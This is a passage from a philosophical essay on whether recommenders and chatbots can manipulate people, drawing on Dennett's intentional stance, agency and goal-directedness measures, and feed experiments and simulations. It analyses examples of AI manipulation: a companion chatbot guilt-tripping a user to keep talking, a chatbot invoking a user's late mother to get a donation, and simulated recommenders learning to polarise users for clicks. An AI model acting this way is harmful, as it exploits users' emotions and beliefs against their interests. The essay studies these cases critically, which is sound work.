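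The injustice account doesn't count the stranger in the shop as a manipulator, since walking past Daniel violates none of his rights. If a recommender chooses posts by coin toss, agitating users has no function, because it doesn't explain the choice. But if people have a right not to be agitated in this way, the injustice account can still count those users as manipulated. Whether that is a strength depends on whether one thinks they were manipulated or merely harmed.

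In other cases, the account stretches "manipulation" far beyond its usual meaning. Klenk discusses underpasses built so low that some citizens could not reach a public beach, and concludes that the architecture manipulated them. But the underpasses removed an option, as a locked gate would, and didn't need to change anyone's beliefs or desires, so most people would call this exclusion.

A chess example raises the opposite difficulty. Iago makes moves on one side of the board so that Othello will defend the wrong place. Klenk allows that Othello may have been "duped" but denies that this is manipulation, because Iago keeps to the rules and does Othello no injustice. Someone who thinks a fair trick can still be manipulative will see this as a counterexample to his account.

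The account has a deeper problem with minor cases, such as flirting or gentle nudges. Klenk says that when these produce manipulated behaviour, the injustice lies in the manipulative behaviour itself. The account then depends on a prior explanation of what makes an influence manipulative, which is the question it was supposed to avoid for machines. It can do without a manipulator only where there is some other injustice, such as a false belief in someone who was entitled to the truth. To apply it to the man with the video app, one would first have to show that he had a right not to be kept awake and afraid, or to something else that the recommender took from him.

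## Intentional stance: treating the system as an agent

People who complain about a video app often say that it wants them to keep watching. Dennett thought that sentences like this could be literally true. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced his idea of a system whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance.

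Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The observer first works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The observer then predicts that the system will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. As a rule, the observer credits the system with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how it arose, for instance that somebody lied to the system.

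Someone playing against a chess program may know nothing about its code and still predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. With the intentional stance, the player can rarely predict the exact move, but can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. The design stance would require knowing how the program evaluates positions. The physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, would require tracking the electricity in the chips, which nobody could do before the game ended.

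### More than a useful pretence

Dennett's bolder claim is that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable in this way. The obvious worry is that this makes belief depend on how ignorant the observer is. Dennett takes up a version of this worry from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do, particle by particle. They would understand a person as completely as an engineer understands a thermostat, which raises the question of whether people would have any beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

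Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they haven't understood what happened. In another example, a woman on the telephone tells her husband he can bring his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The eavesdropper needs hardly any information to make the same prediction, so there must be a pattern to exploit.

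Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defines a pattern more exactly. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, except that some dots have been flipped at random. One can describe the picture by listing every dot, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. As long as the second description is shorter, the pattern is real, even if imperfect. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour, and a person's lapses correspond to the flipped dots.

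The pattern therefore need not match anything inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, holding that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett points out that selection can produce orderly behaviour even when nothing in the system represents the rule, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. On this view, a recommender could want its user to keep watching even if no part of it represents watching or the user, though Ashton's knowledge condition would rule that out.

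Dennett also accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of two equally successful interpretations describes a person's real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently but predict her equally well over the years. They sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself, and each attributes his wrong predictions to noise. Similarly, one observer might say that the video app wants to keep people watching, and another that it wants to show them what they like. Their predictions would mostly agree, and if both observers were right equally often, Dennett would have to allow that neither had found the app's true aim.

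### The thermostat objection

Dennett requires the intentional stance to add predictive power. Without this requirement, the stance would seem to apply to far too many things. For example, one could treat the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but Dennett excludes it because everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

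The thermostat is harder to exclude because the intentional stance works on it, at least a little. It turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett does not exclude it, but he argues that it has very little capacity for belief. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its internal state makes that state a belief about heat. Each added ability, such as recognising shivering people by sight, knowing some geography, or buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, would leave fewer other jobs that suited the device and make it more sensible to say that its states are about this room and its temperature. Dennett sees no point at which a thermostat suddenly becomes a true believer, and people are much further along the same scale.

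DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that views of this type ascribe mental states to too many artificial systems. An attribution that also applies to a thermostat seems too weak to support a serious charge of manipulation. Such a charge can still rest on a matter of degree, as negligence does, but then someone has to set a threshold.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a condition for attributing a goal to a system, which is that the goal should unite behavior that a description of the system's mechanism doesn't. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Physiologists are unlikely to find anything that these episodes share and the rest of the animal's behavior lacks. We can group them only by saying that the animal is after food. A simple thermostat,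 by contrast, closes one switch by one mechanism. "The switch closes below 65 degrees" already covers everything we could explain by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be at 65.

### What "it wants me to keep watching" predicts

Suppose the video app has two clips to choose from at midnight. People watch the first for eight minutes on average, then watch at most one more minute of anything else before going to bed. They watch the second for three minutes, then stay for another twenty. A recommender that ranks clips by how long people are expected to watch each one will show the first. If we treat a recommender as an agent that wants its user to keep watching, and it has had enough experience to learn what users do after each clip, we would predict that it shows the second.

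If the app shows the first clip, the prediction based on what it wants was wrong and the one based on the plainer description was right. If it shows the second, the prediction based on what it wants was right, but an engineer may be able to explain the choice just as well by pointing out that the score covers the whole evening. For someone who knows the score, the list of clips and the rule for choosing among them, "it wants me to keep watching" adds no predictions to an accurate account of the ranking.

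The intentional stance becomes more useful when the app has several ways to keep people watching. Suppose it also chooses when to send notifications, which picture to put on each clip and whether the next clip starts automatically, and the company then switches off automatic play. A description of how the app ranks clips doesn't help predict what will happen to notifications, but "it wants me to keep watching" suggests that they will become more frequent or more tempting. This meets Bennett's condition, because the changes have nothing in common except their effect on viewing. The prediction will come true only if the app is still learning or can plan. Otherwise, people will just watch for less time.

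The intentional stance is more useful with chatbots. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It asks her a question. When she says good night again, it says that it gets lonely, and the next evening it promises her the end of a story. We could say that the chatbot produces likely words, as training has adjusted them, but that would be true of any reply it gave. If we assume it wants her to stay, we can predict that it will try something else when its first attempt fails, and that it won't try if she has just said she is staying for an hour. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that the intentional stance is the best tool available for explaining what large language models (LLMs) do.

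The desires that predict a chatbot's behaviour well in one context may not predict it in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A companion chatbot that pressures its user to keep talking may be a character that someone's instructions called for, and the same model would let the user leave if given other instructions. A claim that the chatbot wants the user to stay therefore needs to specify whether it is about the model, the character or the whole product, and to be supported by behaviour from the relevant range of conversations.

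### An experiment for agency

Dennett leaves it to the observer to judge how well the stance predicts a system's behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment instead. Roughly, it counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

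In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the ice more slippery, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns this and starts heading left in order to slide right counts as an agent.

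The experimenter has to keep the new ice in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. A single trial without warning would reveal nothing, since even a perfectly rational mouse would behave as before.

Another experiment tests whether a system pursues a variable as an end or only as a means. Experimenters cut the connection between the variable and whatever it affects, then check whether the system still responds to changes in what causes it. In the two-post example, suppose agitated users no longer click more than calm ones. Experimenters then vary which post agitates people and let the recommender retrain each time. The recommender will ignore the variation, which shows that agitation was only a means to clicks.

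This is close to Ward and colleagues' guarantee test, since guaranteeing an outcome is one way to change what an action achieves. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the experiment to measure intent. They say that if a system adapts its behaviour in ways that preserve or increase its influence on a person, the behaviour would seem to result from planning.

Kenton and colleagues also reach a different verdict on the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems that learn from reward, the training process is an agent but the frozen policy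 it produces generally isn't. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Their test can also detect influence that an incentive diagram misses. One example is the redesigned recommender, whose score comes from a model of the user's original opinions, so its diagram has no path from her changed opinions to the score. In practice, though, a company would probably build the model from past users' records, and those users' clicks already reflect how earlier posts affected them. If people started reacting differently to posts, the records would change, then the predictions, and then the recommender's policy. The system would be adapting to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe another way to obtain the predictions that may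 avoid this problem. The diagram is the same in both cases, so it is reliable only if nothing else in the system, such as the click predictor, adjusts to how people respond.

The experiment's result still depends on which variables investigators include. If they leave out a system's real goal but include a means to that goal, the procedure will label the means as the goal. A team that recorded users' moods but not their clicks, for example, would conclude that the two-post recommender's goal is to agitate people, when it agitates them to get clicks.

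### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a number, based on Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour. For any goal one might ascribe, they construct a range of model policies, from those that achieve as little of it as possible to those that achieve as much as possible. Each is as random as it can be for its level of success, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then ask how much better the best of these models predicts the system than random guessing would. For a single choice between $n$ options, the measure is

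$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid pa^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $U$ is the goal, $D$ is the choice, $pa^D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $\pi'$ ranges over the model policies. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The mouse in their example can tell which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives an 80% probability to the mouse heading towards the cheese, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Treating each move as a coin toss gives an average of −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always headed for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

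The measure is nearly useless for the original two-post recommender, because a system that makes the same choice every time fits too many goals. Always showing the provocative post is the best policy for total clicks, so it scores 0.69 for that goal. It is the worst policy for clicks on the first post, but it scores 0.69 for that goal too, because the measure counts consistent failure as no less goal-directed than consistent success.

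Variety among users makes the measure more informative. Suppose half of the users are excitable and react as before, while the other half are placid, so that either post leaves only 10% of them agitated. With placid users, the provocative post earns 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.74 clicks and the neutral one earns 0.84. A recommender that can tell the two groups apart will provoke only the excitable users. The goal of getting clicks predicts all its choices and scores 0.69. The goal of agitating people predicts what it shows to excitable users but not what it shows to placid ones, so it scores 0.35. The goal of getting clicks on the first post explains none of its choices and scores 0. These scores fit the verdict that the recommender uses agitation as a means, and only with users whose agitation increases clicks.

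An observer cannot always tell a system's means from its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its target only through another variable, it appears at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. If the recommender earned points only for the second click, and could influence that click only through the user's mood, an observer could not distinguish it from a system whose goal was the mood itself. The distinction might then matter little to someone worried about manipulation.

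The measure can also be used when a suspicion is vague, such as when someone suspects that a recommender is trying to change users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing the score for every goal that concerns those preferences and taking the highest.

In their experiments, a simulated agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding a cliff. Its score for pursuing that goal fell as they made its actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because more policies then succeeded and success was weaker evidence of trying. By the same reasoning, if viewers would have watched almost anything, the long hours they spend in an app are poor evidence that it was trying to keep them there.

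MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough, and outside researchers can seldom run experiments on a commercial recommender. Any system that never acts at random is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. The target has to be an effect of the text on the reader. Even then, two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different situations.

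### Shanahan's warning and the replies

Some researchers worry less about how to measure a language model's goals than about whether to speak of it as having goals at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) does not object to saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes it literally. But language models behave so much like people that it is easy to forget such language is shorthand.

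In Shanahan's example, Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, and both her friend Bob and a simple question-answering program answer Burundi. Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes, whereas the program continues a text with likely words. Shanahan thinks that even the intentional stance doesn't justify saying that the program knows someone will read its answer. If he is right, the program can hardly intend to mislead Alice, because it has no notion that there is anyone to mislead.

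In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. One can ask a person to go and see whether a pot is full of water, but not a program that only exchanges text. The word needs fewer caveats as systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code, or a body. Some readers took Shanahan to be saying that language models are mere word predictors and could never have beliefs, which he denies.

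By this standard, the warning has lost some of its force since 2022. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, describes AI agents that run on their users' devices, manage email and make restaurant reservations. An agent that checks whether someone has opened its message, and writes a different one if she hasn't, is much closer to Bob than Shanahan's program was. Bariach still distrusts mental verbs, but for a different reason, which is that talk of systems "deceiving" people or "resisting" shutdown makes some risks vivid and draws attention away from duller ones, such as systems that satisfy their objective by an unintended shortcut. The video app that makes a man gloomy because gloom increases his viewing time is an example of these duller risks.

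Other philosophers are more willing to ascribe attitudes. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when models use new names to refer to things, this is easier to explain by beliefs, desires and intentions than by details of how the models work. On a view like Dennett's, that is direct evidence that the models have such states. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a wide range of theories of belief and desire and concludes that many of them imply that language agents (systems built around a language model) can have both. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant, because it isn't clear that a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models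 cannot plausibly have those intentions.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes terms that don't require settling this dispute. A system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and likewise for a "quasi-desire". The definition matches Dennett's but drops his claim that this is all there is to believing. Chalmers thinks that what people talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, a chatbot could have a quasi-desire to keep one user talking while the same model has no such desire in another conversation.

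Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives a new version of the thermostat example. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' remarks into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model is not one of degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a given state is a real belief or a quasi-belief.

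That decision may be unavoidable for manipulation. Dennett would deny that the manipulators are mindless, since he holds that a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well enough. Chalmers's terms let us attribute only quasi-intent. Someone who holds that manipulation requires intent can reply that quasi-intent produces quasi-manipulation, and we would then need a further argument that quasi-manipulation wrongs anybody.

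### Four cases

The four notions give different verdicts on the following cases.

- **Chance output:** an untrained chatbot with random settings happens to print a perfect guilt trip.
- **Trap page:** a designer deliberately makes a cancellation page confusing, so that customers give up.
- **Unplanned harm:** the two-post recommender learns from clicks to show the provocative post, though nobody wanted agitated users.
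- **Planned persuasion:** a chatbot works out that a user will donate if she first feels guilty, brings up her late mother, and then asks for money.

The table shows whether each notion applies to the system's influence on the person, leaving aside what its makers intended.

| Case | Incentive | Behavioural intention | Function | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance output | No | No | No | No |
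| Trap page | No, since nothing trains the page | No, since the page never changes | Yes | No, since its design predicts everything |
| Unplanned harm | Yes | Yes if it keeps learning, no if frozen | Yes | Weakly, since its ranking rule predicts as well |
| Planned persuasion | Only if training rewarded such responses | Yes, if it skips the guilt when she already feels it | Only if past success helps to explain the tactic | Yes |

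Only the functional account applies to the trap page, because a thing's function depends on why it exists, regardless of who selected it. An incentive, as Carroll and colleagues define it, requires training, and the other two notions require behaviour that varies with circumstances. If an automated A/B test had chosen the page and kept running, the test and the page together would also satisfy the incentive and behavioural accounts, because the test would drop the confusing version once it stopped retaining customers.

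The accounts differ on the recommender because some are based on a system's history and others on its present conduct. Training rewarded the provocation and explains it, and both facts remain true after the policy is frozen. The behavioural test depends on whether the system would change course, which this recommender can't do once its policy is frozen. The intentional stance gives a weak verdict for a different reason. The recommender makes only one kind of choice, and anyone who knows its estimates can predict that choice without mentioning desires.

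The chatbot reverses the pattern, because its conduct is flexible and directed at the donation, which is all that behavioural intention and the intentional stance require. The other two accounts depend on where the tactic came from. If the chatbot learned it from novels, or an operator told it to raise money by any means, training may never have rewarded it for what people did in response. It seems absurd to withhold the word "intent" from the clearest case of scheming among the four because of where the tactic came from, so an incentive cannot be a necessary condition of manipulative intent in general.

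### A fourth kind of attribution?

Incentive-based accounts usually claim both that training rewarded the influence and that the system reliably acts on that incentive. The first claim is about what training selects for, so it belongs to the design stance. The second is about a pattern in behaviour. Carroll and colleagues come very close to taking the intentional stance when they say that a system with intent "can be understood as" planning. Combining the two claims therefore doesn't seem to create a new kind of attribution.

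Incentive-based accounts add a rule about which desires to ascribe. Dennett's rule is to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, and for people he starts with a familiar list that includes survival, food and comfort. Nobody has such a list for a recommender, so incentive-based accounts use the training objective instead. This prevents observers from inventing desires to fit whatever the system has just done, as with the lectern. It can also help them choose between "it wants to keep people watching" and "it wants to show them what they like" when both predict equally well. If training rewarded viewing time, the rule favours the first. Dennett would presumably see this as falling back on the design stance, and he might deny that it reveals the app's real desire. But the rule gives investigators a reason for their choice that they can check.

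A system's training objective can be a misleading guide to its goal, though. In the CoinRun experiment, training rewarded an agent for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the right. The objective is therefore only a first guess, which must be revised if the system's behaviour contradicts it.

Incentive-based intent is best understood as a disciplined version of the intentional stance, but only for systems that vary their means. For a frozen recommender with one way of holding people's attention, the account shows only that training gave the behaviour a function, and calling this intent mainly adds a suggestion of blame. The stance is more useful when applied to the recommender together with its regular retraining. Suppose the company bans provocative posts, and a month later the retrained app is keeping people awake with cliffhangers. No one could have predicted this from the old ranking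 rule, but someone who had inferred from the training objective that the app wants people to keep watching would have expected something like it.

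## Recommenders that optimise engagement: influence nobody planned

The charge that a video app manipulates its users usually rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Training rewards engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits.
2. How much people engage depends on their beliefs, moods and habits.
3. Recommendations can change those beliefs, moods and habits.
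4. Training finds recommendations that raise engagement by changing people, and keeps them for that reason.
5. Influence that a system keeps for that reason is manipulative.

All five claims could be true of an app whose engineers only wanted to show people clips they would like. The first three could also be true of an app that changes people by accident, as the stranger in the shop changed Daniel's mood. An effect becomes something like a purpose when the claim about what training finds and keeps is also true, and that claim is the hardest of the five to test on a real platform.

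### What platforms reward

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with each one in any of ten ways, including retweeting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "favourite", according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Many platforms also survey users about which posts they want to see, but still rank mainly by engagement.

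Ranking items by engagement is not quite the same as training a model to increase it. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a common industry practice in which a model predicts the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, and the service shows the items with the highest predictions. Training scores such a model on accuracy, so an unexpected click counts against it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored this way can improve either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Its incentive is therefore towards predictable users, while engagement enters through the ranking rule and the company's choice of which version to keep. Recommenders that learn by reinforcement from clicks or watch time are trained to increase engagement itself, and Kasirzadeh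 and Evans say Facebook and other large platforms had begun to adopt them.

Few people doubt that engagement depends on users' states of mind, and some designers rely on this openly. *Impatient Bandits* describes a recommender by Maystre and colleagues that adds a second model to forecast how strong a user's listening habit with an item will become. Its designers assumed that recommendations satisfy people in the long run partly by helping them form such habits. In this case the designers did plan the influence, and few listeners would object to gaining a favourite weekly programme.

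### What a feed does to people

The best evidence that recommendations change people comes from randomised experiments on real feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other party.

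Switching the algorithm off did not move people's views back. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes. However, the people who started on each feed had mostly chosen it or kept the default, so the two groups may differ in unmeasured ways.

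Other experimenters have reordered the algorithmic feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to change what 1,256 users of X saw for a week. On a 100-degree scale, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party when the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed, and 2.48 degrees colder when it added such posts. The anger people reported while scrolling fell by about five points out of 100 when the posts were moved down and rose by about as much when they were added, but a survey after the experiment found no effect on emotions.

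*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. One ranking favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts over insults and outrage, and another added news from a range of outlets. Together, the five rankings lowered an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse.

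These experiments show that the order of posts can change what people think and feel. But the average effects on political attitudes were small, and they don't show that a feed can keep an unemployed man gloomy for six months. In two of the three experiments, researchers chose the new order, so the resulting changes in attitude cannot be evidence of what training selects.

### Simulations of learned influence

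Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of researchers used simulated users to find out whether training would discover profitable ways of changing people.

Krueger and colleagues considered recommenders that learn only from the next click. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and "revealed" if the system would learn the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and training. Training on the next click is supposed to hide the incentive to change users, but they suspected that a second layer of training could reveal it.

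The second layer they studied is population-based training. Several copies of a system learn in parallel, and a procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly varies the new copies' settings. Suppose twenty copies of the video app's recommender each learn from single clicks, and one happens to favour provocative posts slightly. By the end of the week its users are more agitated and click more, so the procedure copies it. After many rounds most of the surviving recommenders provoke people, although each learned only from the next click. Engineers do much the same by hand when they keep whichever version has the best monthly figures.

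The clearest demonstration was a game in which an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. An agent that considers only the current round should still defect, and agents trained on the current round alone did. When population-based training with large populations was added, the agents often learned to cooperate.

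Even the second layer wasn't always necessary. A Q-learner that ignored future rewards mostly cooperated in three out of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last action, its estimates mixed the reward for the current action with the reward from the previous one, and it ended up rating cooperation about as highly as defection. A recommender could make the same mistake if it kept provoking the same people and credited today's post with clicks that came from agitating them yesterday.

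Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article at the top of the feed makes a user more interested in its topic, and that poorly served users use the service less, so some drift in users' interests and in the mix of users was inevitable. Population-based training sped up both kinds of drift. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, however, it increased drift only if they were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it below that level. The researchers also tried moving each learner between separate groups of users so that it would not benefit from its own influence. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

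In a paper first circulated in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender with a long horizon. It shows each simulated user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives one point of reward per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking a post from either of the other sources. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, her probability of clicking her own side's posts tends to rise, up to a ceiling of 0.75. The recommender is a Q-learner whose only inputs are which posts it has shown and which ones the user clicked.

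With partisans, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it showed her mostly posts from the other side, which she seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed her posts from her own side. Rough arithmetic shows why this could bring more clicks. If a strongly left-wing user never changed, 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. If 10 right-wing posts were enough to polarise her to the ceiling, they would bring one click and the remaining 20 left-wing posts would bring 15, for a total of 16. The recommender used the same strategy on kinds of partisan that were absent from its training. Centrists, whom no post could polarise, got mostly centrist posts.

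Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations had no effect on preferences. This condition is close to Ashton's later test of aim, applied to the whole learning process, and the simulated recommender meets it. Without the effect on preferences, training would be unlikely to produce a policy that fills a quarter of the session with posts the user ignores nine times out of ten.

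A much cruder rule earned almost as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had the best record. Its random posts must still have polarised some users by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training produced deliberate polarisation for so small a gain. A company in this position would also lose little by ruling the strategy out.

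The assumption that seeing opposing views hardens people in their own is the weak point. Some earlier research supports it, but Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side slightly reduced hostility. If most people react that way, the strategy would fail on them, and a recommender trained on real clicks would not learn it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that maximised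 immediate engagement, and it led most users to similar preferences. The second recommender also pushed users towards those preferences, but less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues then judged the items people chose by the preferences those people had started with. The long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99, so people using the long-term recommender ended up with items they would initially have found worthless. When the long-term recommender was trained with a penalty for departing from users' initial preferences, and from the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, its score rose to 6.21 and its engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that long-term training would lead the recommender to act on the incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ.

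All three simulations are best read as showing what is possible. If changing people in some way raises a system's reward, ordinary training methods can find that way, sometimes even when designers have tried to prevent it. In later theoretical work, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) gives a formal model in which personalised ranking by engagement can polarise an audience. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that a feed influences them. These people can limit the change in their opinions by consuming less of the feed, but people unaware of the influence don't have that defence.

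### Does changing people pay on real platforms?

To show that a real feed's influence was selected, researchers would have to show that users changed by the feed engage more and that the ranking would be different if they didn't. The field experiments provide mixed evidence on the first point.

In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, showing people more or less hostile content made no measurable difference to their time on X, reposts or favourites. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The experiment detected no benefit to X that week from making people colder towards their opponents, though a longer study might find one that builds up slowly.

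The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it. X may have been optimising for something other than desktop time. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer that a recommender must have learned to provoke users just because training would reward it.

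The most promising candidate for selected influence is the change in whom people follow. X's algorithm led users to follow new accounts, which changed what those users saw later, and engagement rose. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the new accounts caused the rise, or whether X's ranking promotes such accounts because following them keeps people coming back. Someone with access to the platform could train two versions of the ranking algorithm, one rewarded for engagement that comes through newly followed accounts and one not, and compare what they show users.

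### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that the feed satisfies tastes people already have. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a large short-video platform. In a randomised experiment, the platform boosted clips of celebrities urging viewers to rest between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity clips, so it lacked data on how much those users liked them until the campaign supplied it. The recommender then kept serving related clips.

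This supports the claim that retraining keeps whatever raises use, which in this case went against the campaign's whole purpose. But if Luo and colleagues are right, the campaign mostly revealed a taste for celebrity clips rather than created it. That is hard to establish, since a week of watching them could also create that taste.

If people's existing tastes explain everything, the argument fails because recommendations don't change the relevant states of mind. By the guarantee test, the recommender intends people to watch but does not intend to change them. The function of its choices is to hold attention, not to change anyone. From the intentional stance, "it wants to keep people watching" and "it wants to show them what they like" predict its behaviour equally well. An incentive to change people may still exist, but the system isn't acting on it.

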